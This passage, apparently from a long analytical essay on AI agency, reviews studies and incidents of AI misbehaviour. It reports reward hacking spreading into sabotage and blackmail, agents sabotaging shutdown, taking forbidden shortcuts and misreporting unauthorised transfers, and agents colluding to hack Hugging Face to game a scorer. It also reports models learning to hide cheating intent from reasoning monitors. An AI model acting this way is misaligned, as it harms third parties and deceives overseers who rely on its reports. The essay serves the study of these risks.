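Researchers largely prevented the spread by telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat but didn't become broadly misaligned. Researchers call this inoculation prompting.

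This result is evidence that rewards alone don't determine what a model becomes. The grader rewarded the same tricks in both cases, and only the description of them differed. It seems to have mattered whether the text presented the cheating as disobedience or as following instructions, as it did for the models trained to write insecure code. This sensitivity to wording further supports the persona selection model, but it isn't reassuring, because it also let a narrow habit spread into sabotage.

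Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude, but two teams have tried it on open models. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests, much like the edited tests in the shop example, were wrong and would fail a correct program. The prompt hinted at the available ways to cheat. By the end of most runs, the model cheated nearly every time. The cheating models then misbehaved more on a set of misconduct tests, including one where the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague. Misconduct did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

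Inoculation prompting worked here too. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models cheated but scored about the same on the misconduct tests as models that had never learned to. Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same effect in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. Its answers then favored cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had learned to cheat without either intervention, with combined misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's answers about its own conduct are evidently a poor predictor of how further training will affect it.

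The second team, at the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used four open models from two families. They also trained a copy of each model in exactly the same way but with the tricks disabled, a control needed to isolate the effect of the tricks.

Golechha and colleagues found that most of the models learned to cheat but did not consistently misbehave in other ways. After reading documents about how to cheat, one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed its colleague in 65% of trials. In a second run that changed only the random seed, it did so in 39%. Averaged over all the tests, the model misbehaved only 13% of the time in the first run and 10% in the second. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B showed hardly any increase in misconduct when it learned how to cheat from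 its prompt. A copy of the Olmo model that had no chance to cheat also became slightly more prone to misconduct. Without that copy for comparison, this increase would have looked like an effect of cheating.

Inoculation prompting gave no clear benefit in Golechha and colleagues' experiments. On two of the misconduct tests, the models that had received such prompts misbehaved the most. However, they trained only one model for each wording, and they penalized drift from the original model, which they later suspected had reduced the spread. Jose and Stastny's comparison deserves more weight on this point because it had five runs per condition.

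In some runs with the penalty, the model wrote out an honest-looking attempt to solve the problem and then cheated anyway. Without the penalty, its reasoning mentioned the trick more often. Only a few runs support this, and the researchers are cautious about it. But if it holds up, keeping a model close to its original way of writing may preserve the appearance of human reasoning while its behavior changes.

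All of these experiments vary the training, so they provide little evidence about the loop. Most of the models had some post-training before the experiments began. Only the Olmo models trained on the documents started as true base models, and even they received brief instruction training before reinforcement learning.

### When the prompt supplies the goal

Other researchers vary the model's situation without changing its training. In the most widely discussed example, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed models inside fictional companies and threatened to replace them. Some models used extortion or leaked confidential information. The models had received no special training for the experiment, so their behaviour must have come from the prompt, the scaffold and their developers' earlier training.

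Critics of experiments like this say that giving a model compromising information just as it faces replacement resembles the plot of a thriller, so the model may simply be playing a role. They also say that the model may recognise that it is being tested, and that instructions can be ambiguous. One team reported that models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish some simple maths problems, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later found that unclear instructions could explain much of this behaviour.

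The role-play objection is a version of the predictor argument, since it explains the misconduct as a likely continuation of the text. This explanation may well be right, but it doesn't make the conduct harmless. A model that blackmails an executive because a set of emails resembles a thriller might do the same with a real inbox that resembled one. The objection is much stronger as a point about frequency, because how often models misbehave in thriller-like scenarios is weak evidence of how often they would in ordinary offices.

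Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed their experiment around these complaints. They gave ten models the same simple scaffold and seven routine computer jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut. The researchers then changed one feature of the situation at a time and had a program check what each agent had actually done. There were 210 runs in each condition:

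| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| As above, but the task is critical | 1.9% |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The agents almost never took the shortcut once it was useless, even though they still had permission to. They were choosing it for what it achieved, so habit and a taste for rule-breaking are poor explanations. Raising the stakes made no difference, which counts against the idea that dramatic wording drives the behaviour.

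Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, and in most cases the researchers reviewed, the agent had tried the official route first. In the budget job, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team, on the grounds that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 met the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

Most agents behaved like GPT-5.5. Even with the official route blocked, agents did not take the shortcut in more than four runs in five. Across the whole experiment, they took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), including 18 in conditions that allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Since all ten models ran in the same scaffold, the loop alone can't determine whether an agent breaks rules. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder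 of the policy reduced use of the shortcut from 13 of 18 runs to 4.

Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim this was deliberate deception, and they found no evidence of coherent plans against users.

Test recognition remains the hardest problem to rule out. A search of the agents' visible text found 11 clear cases of a model suspecting a test, and in ten of them the model didn't take the shortcut. The search couldn't detect suspicions the models didn't express. Golechha and colleagues found that telling one of their cheating models it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave well. The effect was small and they tested only two models, but it suggests that a model may look safer than it is when it recognises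 a test. In a scenario that invites role-play, recognition could just as easily make a model look worse.

### The experiment that is still missing

Oh and colleagues isolate the effect of a better scaffold on a base model's success. The copies trained with the tricks disabled show the effect of rewarding a trick when training is otherwise the same. The useless shortcut shows that an agent's choices depend on the results of those choices. None of the studies fills all four cells of the grid with one base model while also measuring what the system is aiming at, so nobody can say how much of a trained agent's rule-breaking would appear in its base model if that model ran in a suitable loop.

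The methods already exist. Researchers could train one copy of an Olmo base model on programming tasks with editable tests and another on the same tasks with locked tests. They could run the base model and the two trained copies both ways, prompting the base model with half-finished work logs. They could then tell each version that the owner will delete the tests.

If the base model, run in a loop, edited the tests as often as the trained copies did, and kept doing so after being told the tests no longer mattered, it would look like a predictor continuing a familiar kind of log. If only the copy trained with editable tests edited them, and it stopped once the edits were useless, its training would have produced something closer to a goal. Using Olmo matters because its developers have published its pretraining data. For most other base models, outsiders can't check how many agent logs were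 in the pretraining data.

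## What do real incidents show about goal pursuit?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The incident had no control group, so we can't use it to separate the effects of training from those of the agent loop. But the victim was real, and investigators could read what the agents wrote as they worked.

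### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found one another through shared storage. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

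Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to use couldn't give them the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* instead counts the tasks that no model had ever solved. There were 198 of these among the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198.

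Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, and they could have submitted those flags for full marks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version didn't have, and attacked Hugging Face largely to try to find out how the scorer worked.

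Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. Most agents had several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
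| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. According to the same analysis, about 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or records. OpenAI's own account puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

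They also knew the attack was out of bounds. One agent called it "outside intended scope", then wrote "However task impossible, peers doing it" and decided to continue. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

### Learned pursuit of scores

One explanation is that training on outcomes taught the model to get a passing score by whatever means worked. OpenAI reviewed the training runs that contributed to the internal model and found that cheating and attempts to probe the computer systems around the task had both become more common over those runs. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a hidden software library obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward.

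This fits what the agents did with impossible tasks, since training favours exploits most where honest work fails. At least 20% of the agents also showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the purpose was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, which also fits.

However, the agents were pursuing a score they had partly imagined. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "failed metagame", meaning the agents reasoned about how they would be graded and got it wrong. They spent days working on a check they knew about only from a paper, which a simple habit of repeating whatever had earned reward does not explain well. They were acting on a belief about the grader, much as the late version of o3 did in the promise-breaking experiment.

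The pursuit of scores also doesn't explain why some agents helped others at a risk to their own task.

### Loyalty to peers

An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never finds out how the scorer treated it. Some agents arranged to send this information to the board after they had finished, even though a mistake could make them fail. One called this altruistic. Others carried out experiments that could end their own runs, sometimes after heavy pressure from their peers.

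Many of these sacrifices were smaller than they sound. The agents that recruited volunteers looked for agents with little budget left, or argued that the scorer would disqualify a volunteer anyway. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed collecting information about the scorer abandoned its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

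But having little to lose isn't a reason to help. An agent that cared only about its own score, and believed that score was already lost, would have had no preference either way, so something else must have led this agent to help.

Human-like loyalty could be part of the explanation. Pretraining text is full of people who help their teammates, and a network given hundreds of messages from colleagues in trouble may well continue the text as a colleague would. Under the persona selection model, the message board could have led the network to take on the character of a team member. The agents' excitement also fits this explanation. When one discovered the board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

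Nobody has traced this loyalty to pretraining, though, and it could also come from training in collaboration. OpenAI trains its models to use an official tool to divide work between several agents. It believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training. It also found that the more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one training run. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration might also explain why agents treated each other's messages as instructions.

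Some of the apparent loyalty looks more like obedience. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent then continued as though it had permission.

Either source of the loyalty is a problem for the imitation argument. If it came from human text, the model copied people's readiness to go along with a group as well as their restraint. If it came from reinforcement learning, the model was no longer just copying people. Running the base model in the same loop with the same messages could help show which source was responsible.

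### The set-up

The third explanation is that OpenAI put capable agents in a situation where trouble was likely. The agents shared storage, many had impossible tasks, some could keep working for days, and OpenAI had left out safeguards that it uses in its products.

The evidence for this is good. Board activity was concentrated on unsolved tasks, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to do more reasoning. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Using the scaffold and system prompt from its public products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from the company responsible, but OpenAI got it by changing the situation and measuring the effect, an advantage over explanations based only on what the agents wrote.

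It also agrees with the earlier experiment in which agents broke rules much more often when the official procedure was blocked.

People's decisions also shaped the conditions in which the agents acted. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that agents left one another files of notes during training in May, when researchers gave them tasks that should have been impossible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

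The set-up explains why the attack happened when it did, but an impossible task doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to attack another company. The agent could instead report that the task is impossible. OpenAI also quotes agents under the same conditions that saw the attack on the board and refused to take part, including one that called it "clearly unethical".

The three explanations are compatible, and each accounts for a different part of what happened. Training to pursue scores best explains what the agents were trying to achieve, and the set-up explains why so many of them got stuck and could reach one another. Cooperation explains how one agent's request for help grew into an attack by hundreds, but where that cooperation came from is the least certain part of the account.

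### Why the group may be the right unit

No single agent carried out the whole project. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the newcomer, sometimes through other agents.

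As a group, the agents largely meet the working definition of goal-directed. When one way of getting past the imagined check failed, they tried others. They moved to Hugging Face in large numbers once the attack there began to succeed, and their activity fell when the attack turned up little about the scorer. The fall in activity is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large batch of runs ended at about the same time.

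Learning how the scorer worked also made more sense for the group than for any one agent, because an agent couldn't learn from its own submission but the agents still running could.

The board also gave the group a shared memory. If one agent gave up or ran out of budget, the next agent could still find the plan there.

The agents coordinated poorly, duplicating work, ignoring requests to pause and getting in each other's way. They never found a general way past the scorer during the period that Wijk and colleagues examined. Activity dropped sharply after the runs of the attack's main coordinators ended early on 12 July, so the group depended heavily on a few members.

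The group could be goal-directed even if some members didn't have its goal. An agent might only have answered a question or waited when asked to, so a monitor that checked each agent separately could miss what they were doing together.

### How reliable the investigation is

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it let them use its models for free, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

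OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They also say that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their findings.

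Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they can't rule it out.

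These problems affect the findings about motive more than those about scale. The investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, but deciding whether an agent helped out of loyalty requires interpretation. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out the real cause of its behaviour.

The investigation was also narrow in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked for an analysis of events only between 7 and 13 July. The investigators give 26 June as the official starting date, but nearly all their records came from that week. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

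The work also fell short of what METR had recommended. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and search their training data. METR also suggested retraining models without parts of that data to see what changed. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model, and their remit didn't cover how its behaviour arose in training. The only detailed explanation of the training is therefore OpenAI's, which Wijk and colleagues didn't check.

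A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticises OpenAI's technical report for treating the problem as mostly ordinary. It also says that the technical report, unlike the independent report, includes almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's accompanying blog post does quote some of it.

### How common this behaviour is

If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, at most 3.5% of them joined the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. The 3.5% figure is low partly because few agents found the board, and the 90% figure is also biased because agents already looking for ways to cheat were more likely to find it.

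Cheating on tests is much more common than attacks on outside companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes these as runs that appeared successful but in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated.

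The 16% is the share of successes that involved cheating, not the share of all attempts. If agents made 100 attempts, succeeding honestly in 21 and by cheating in 4, cheating would account for 16% of the 25 successes but only 4% of the attempts. The 16% also excludes failed attempts to cheat, so it doesn't measure how often agents tried.

The Decoder notes that METR's report also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escaping test environments and making up results. We can't calculate a rate without knowing how many runs these came from, but the incidents show that the problem isn't confined to one company.

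Models also differ widely. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other publicly tested model. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and considered neither figure reliable.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a testing environment accidentally gave them internet access. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. Like the OpenAI agents, all these models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking.

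In a later assessment, Anthropic says that some of its training environments encourage misaligned behaviour and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove them. It also says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. The incidents at this second company may therefore also have happened because models learned to pursue scores, though Anthropic's statement doesn't prove that faulty environments caused these particular incidents.

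Anthropic had not seen signs of misalignment this severe in its pre-release tests. It has since added a test that gives a model a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution, much like the tasks many of the ExploitGym agents faced.

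## Can the safety of a predictor be kept in a system that acts?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran in a loop, on models that OpenAI had trained for results, and without some of the company's usual safeguards. A defender of the predictor argument can accept that such systems are dangerous and still hope that developers could build useful ones that keep a predictor's safety. Researchers have suggested keeping the system a predictor, limiting further training, giving the character it plays good aims, and reading its plans. These proposals protect different premises of the argument, and systems that use them would have to compete with agents built without them.

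### Choosing what to predict

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues propose getting useful work out of a pure predictor by carefully choosing what it predicts. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into text on the internet, and then into training data. The model treats a prompt as words the camera has picked up, and infers what sort of world would have produced them. For example, a user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the paper she publishes a year later.

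This preserves the no-stake argument as long as the network chooses each output only because it is the best prediction. A network that chose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict would already be steering what comes next. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to produce the safe kind of network more readily than one with other aims, because prediction is such a simple objective. But they also list a power-seeking deceptive agent among the things a pretrained network might turn out to be. They concede that we could not safely use a model for anything if we knew only that it had been trained to predict.

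Their main worry is that the predictor may predict the output of a dangerous AI without the user realising. Suppose machines write 1% of research papers, and one machine-written paper in 100 solves a certain hard problem, while only one human-written paper in 10,000 does. Out of a million papers, machines would have written 100 of the solutions and people 99. A user who asks for a solution therefore has about an even chance of getting a prediction of a machine-written paper, and that chance rises as the problem gets harder. Adding a human author's name to the prompt helps only partly, because the predictor treats the name as more text, and the name could be false.

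Hubinger and colleagues recommend the approach for human-level and slightly superhuman work, and don't claim that it would be safe beyond that.

### A predictor of what is true

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. He, Cohen and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A language model estimates which words come next, whereas Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a given statement is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched in June 2025, gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the predictor might assign 5%.

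The Scientist AI's training data would also be different. A language model trained on a story with the line "I won't let them switch me off" learns to write similar lines. The Scientist AI's data would instead record that a certain author wrote the line, and the system would learn to explain why. Only measurements, proofs and the results of running code would count as facts.

This design deliberately gives up the imitation argument. Bengio and his co-authors, including Michael Cohen, who defended imitators with Hutter, think imitating human drives such as self-preservation is one way an AI could acquire goals nobody intended. They rely instead on a stronger version of the no-stake argument, which they call consequence-invariance. Under this condition, training must never reward a predictor for what happens after somebody uses its predictions. LawZero illustrates the danger of such rewards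 with a footballer playing for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the match to be right.

A predictor can also affect the world without having a goal of doing so. If forecasting a bank's collapse would cause it, and forecasting the bank's survival would save it, either forecast would be accurate, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one is given. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

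Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prove that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. Their bound is:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Untrained, randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

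They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but the intuition that R is tiny relies heavily on that assumption. A hidden goal would be a common cause of all 10,000 errors, so they could occur together far more often than the calculation implies. The proof takes only a few lines, and the main question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either in practice. They write that experiments could show that R is too large but couldn't on their own establish that it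 is small.

Most of the system also remains to be built. The 2026 paper specifies what converting ordinary text into labelled claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm and leaves much of the testing to future work. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany, partly for computing power. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system. So there is no public evidence yet of how well a large version would predict, or whether it would stay free of goals.

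### How a loop turns answers into actions

According to Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the things a system is able to do. Their design limits the last two while increasing intelligence. But a scaffold can put both back in a few lines of code:

1. List some commands the system could run.
2. For each one, ask the predictor how likely the goal is to be met if the command runs.
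3. Run the command with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the next question, and repeat until the goal is met.

Suppose somebody connects an honest predictor to the shop program, and it gives these invented answers:

| Possible command | Chance that all twelve tests pass | Chance that customers pay the right total |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one subtraction | 90% | 90% |
| Remove both subtractions | 1% | 1% |
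| Edit the two failing tests | 99% | 1% |

If the scaffold's goal is passing tests, it edits the tests. This can happen even if every probability in the table is correct and the predictor has no preference about the outcome, because the goal is in the rule that picks the highest probability. Switching to the question in the last column fixes this case, but the owner has to know which question to ask.

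*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the same problem on a larger scale. A planner that picks the action with the most happy people on camera in a predictor's output might choose one that makes people look happy on camera without being happy. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise against using a predictor for direct planning in this way unless we can extract its information about the world beyond the camera.

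Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that feeding their predictor's outputs and new observations into its next query would turn it into an agent, so they want every query to start afresh. The group's 2026 safety argument explicitly excludes agents built on top of the predictor. Even complete success would therefore support only the claim that the predictor has no goals, not the claim that the deployed system is only a predictor.

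### The predictor as a guardrail

A predictor could also check the actions of an agent someone else built. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would forecast the consequences, and a separate program would decide whether to allow the installation.

Bengio and colleagues base such decisions on log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. The guardrail blocks an output if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance of harm from answering. If the chance without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the log-odds by 3.75, from −4.60 to −0.85, which is enough to reach any sensible threshold.

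A series of small risks is harder to catch. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and an agent takes 300 actions, each raising the log-odds of some disaster by 0.02. The guardrail would allow all of them. If the effects added up, the total increase would be 6, enough to raise the chance of disaster from one in 10,000 to nearly 4%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable outputs can combine in this way. They suggest a risk budget for the whole run, but leave the details to later work.

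The guardrail also has to recognise what the agent is doing. If an agent finds a new way to break into a computer and the predictor doesn't recognise the method, the guardrail won't stop it, even if the predictor is honest. For this reason, *AI Safety* treats the predictor as one component alongside independent verification and controls on the rest of the system.

### Limiting what training rewards

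Developers who do want a trained agent could keep it close to the original model by using the penalty that makes it "still a predictor, given success". This helps keep true the unstated premise that the product is still roughly the pretrained predictor. But the penalty makes the agent somewhat less capable, and many published training recipes now leave it out, so this safeguard is becoming less common among the developers who would have to use it.

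Another option is to reward the steps as well as the result. A grader could give the shop agent credit for finding the extra subtraction and mark it down for opening the test file to change the expected totals. An exploit then has to look acceptable at every step, and the model gains nothing from a result unless the grader saw a good reason for it.

How much ability a system loses when its steps are graded depends on whether the grader can judge those steps. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to grade each step of a mathematical solution and another to grade only whole solutions. The step grader was better at picking out correct solutions, so grading steps didn't reduce ability there. But they used the graders to choose among finished solutions, and didn't train the model that wrote the solutions on the step grades.

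DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing R1 and reported the attempt among its failures. The company had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether an intermediate step was right. Using a model as the grader also made reward hacking more likely, and retraining the grader took extra computing power. No major developer appears to have reported training a leading agent mainly on step rewards.

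A more fundamental drawback is that a grader can't reward a good step it doesn't understand. Outcome-based training can reinforce a strategy that no person would have approved in advance, so it can go beyond human methods but is also hard to trust. Developers who limit training to approved steps give up some of that potential in exchange for a system that is easier to trust.

### Giving the character good aims

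If an assistant's goals belong mostly to the character it plays, developers could accept that the system pursues goals and try to make sure the character is a decent one. This would restore the imitation argument in a new form, because developers would choose whom the model imitates.

Marks and colleagues want to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, because fiction is full of bad role models for an AI, such as the Terminator. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI in the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave better, while more descriptions of malign AI made it behave worse. New stories could also show traits that are rare in existing characters, such as being comfortable with being switched off. Marks and colleagues see Anthropic's constitution for Claude partly as a description of a new kind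 of character for the model to play.

They also recommend asking what each piece of training implies about the character. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its standing instructions secret. Training it to say that it doesn't know them would work, but would also teach the model that the Assistant is someone who lies. The developer could instead train it to say that it can't discuss them, which keeps the secret without teaching the model that the Assistant lies.

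In the *Shallow Beliefs* experiment, changing what a model said about cheating didn't stop its misconduct from spreading. This suggests that a character that describes its values well may not keep them under further training.

A 2026 forum post, *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts the persona selection model as roughly true and agrees that shaping the character works on current systems. It argues that the method will fail for superintelligence, because no training text shows how a superintelligent version of the character would behave. If a baby were between a robot and the coffee machine it needed to use, a friendly character wouldn't suggest kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up, because human writing makes clear what a friendly person would do. But a superintelligence would face choices involving concepts that no human has had. The post illustrates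 this with made-up words, asking whether a virtuous Claude would prefer "plorking" humanity's "greenge" or "warthing" it.

The model would have to extrapolate, and according to the post, it would probably do so differently from a person. People who became far more intelligent in a way they endorsed would learn and reflect as they did so, and their values would develop with their understanding. A model that became superintelligent by working through enormous numbers of programming and mathematics problems would have developed very differently.

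One commenter replied that people have no superintelligent role models either, so the same objection applies to most plans for making humans more intelligent. Another expected the aims that developers reinforce throughout training to persist, since a model wouldn't suddenly notice that it was superintelligent and have to guess how to behave. On this view, the greater danger is a character that only pretends to be good until it is powerful enough to stop. A third suggested using shaped characters only to build trustworthy AI safety researchers of about human ability, which could then work on the harder problem.

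The replies weaken the claim that failure is certain, but they don't show that a character's values would survive such a large change. The post's argument is much weaker for an agent that repairs shop software, since human writing covers nearly every moral choice it is likely to face. That could change if much longer post-training produced agency outside any character, as Marks and colleagues think possible. Shaping the character would not affect that agency.

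### Reading the plans

The last safeguard is to have people or another model check the system's written plans before it acts. This doesn't depend on the system lacking goals. Being able to check plans this way was the main attraction of building agents from language models, and long tasks still seem to require the system to write its plans out.

Material that developers published in 2026 gives this qualified support. The extracts that OpenAI released after the Hugging Face attack show agents writing openly that they were out of bounds, so a monitor reading the text could have recognised the problem. However, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic are unsure whether reasoning will stay readable. They expect it to remain in ordinary language if a model treats it as something the Assistant is thinking. If the model treats it as a private calculation that helps produce the Assistant's reply, training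 could turn it into what researchers call "neuralese", text that helps the model but that people can't follow. In general, a monitor that finds an incriminating plan in the text has good evidence of a problem, but innocent-looking text is much weaker evidence that there isn't one.

Using a model's written reasoning as a training signal can make that reasoning less trustworthy. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it could learn to leave out the intention and keep cheating. Developers can avoid this by not training against the reasoning they want to monitor, but then they have to leave bad reasoning uncorrected.

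The Scientist AI would instead break an argument into separate statements, give each a probability and calculate its answer from them, so training would penalise an explanation that didn't support the answer. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network could still contain knowledge that it can't express in words, and that a hidden process might use that knowledge.

### Tools and agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one. The driver can reject it, and tricking her into accepting it would serve no goal of the program. Karnofsky's tool and an agent might do the same calculation about which action is best, but the tool shows the result to a person, while the agent takes the action. A long-standing objection to safer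 designs is that they will lose to more useful ones.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument is that a person who must approve every action is slow and expensive, so a company that removes the person will beat one that doesn't. A coding agent that makes 300 tool calls would need two and a half hours of a person's attention if each approval took 30 seconds. Even if everyone preferred tools, a tool whose user always accepts its advice is already nearly an agent, and automating the user's approval saves money.

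He also argued that agents would be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how to use its computing time will learn more than one that only answers questions. Training it to make those choices well means rewarding it for results, so the pressure towards agents affects how developers train systems as well as how people use them.

The decade since mostly supports the economic argument. People put question-answering models into loops as soon as they could, and companies then trained models to work in those loops instead of keeping the safer design Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had hoped for.

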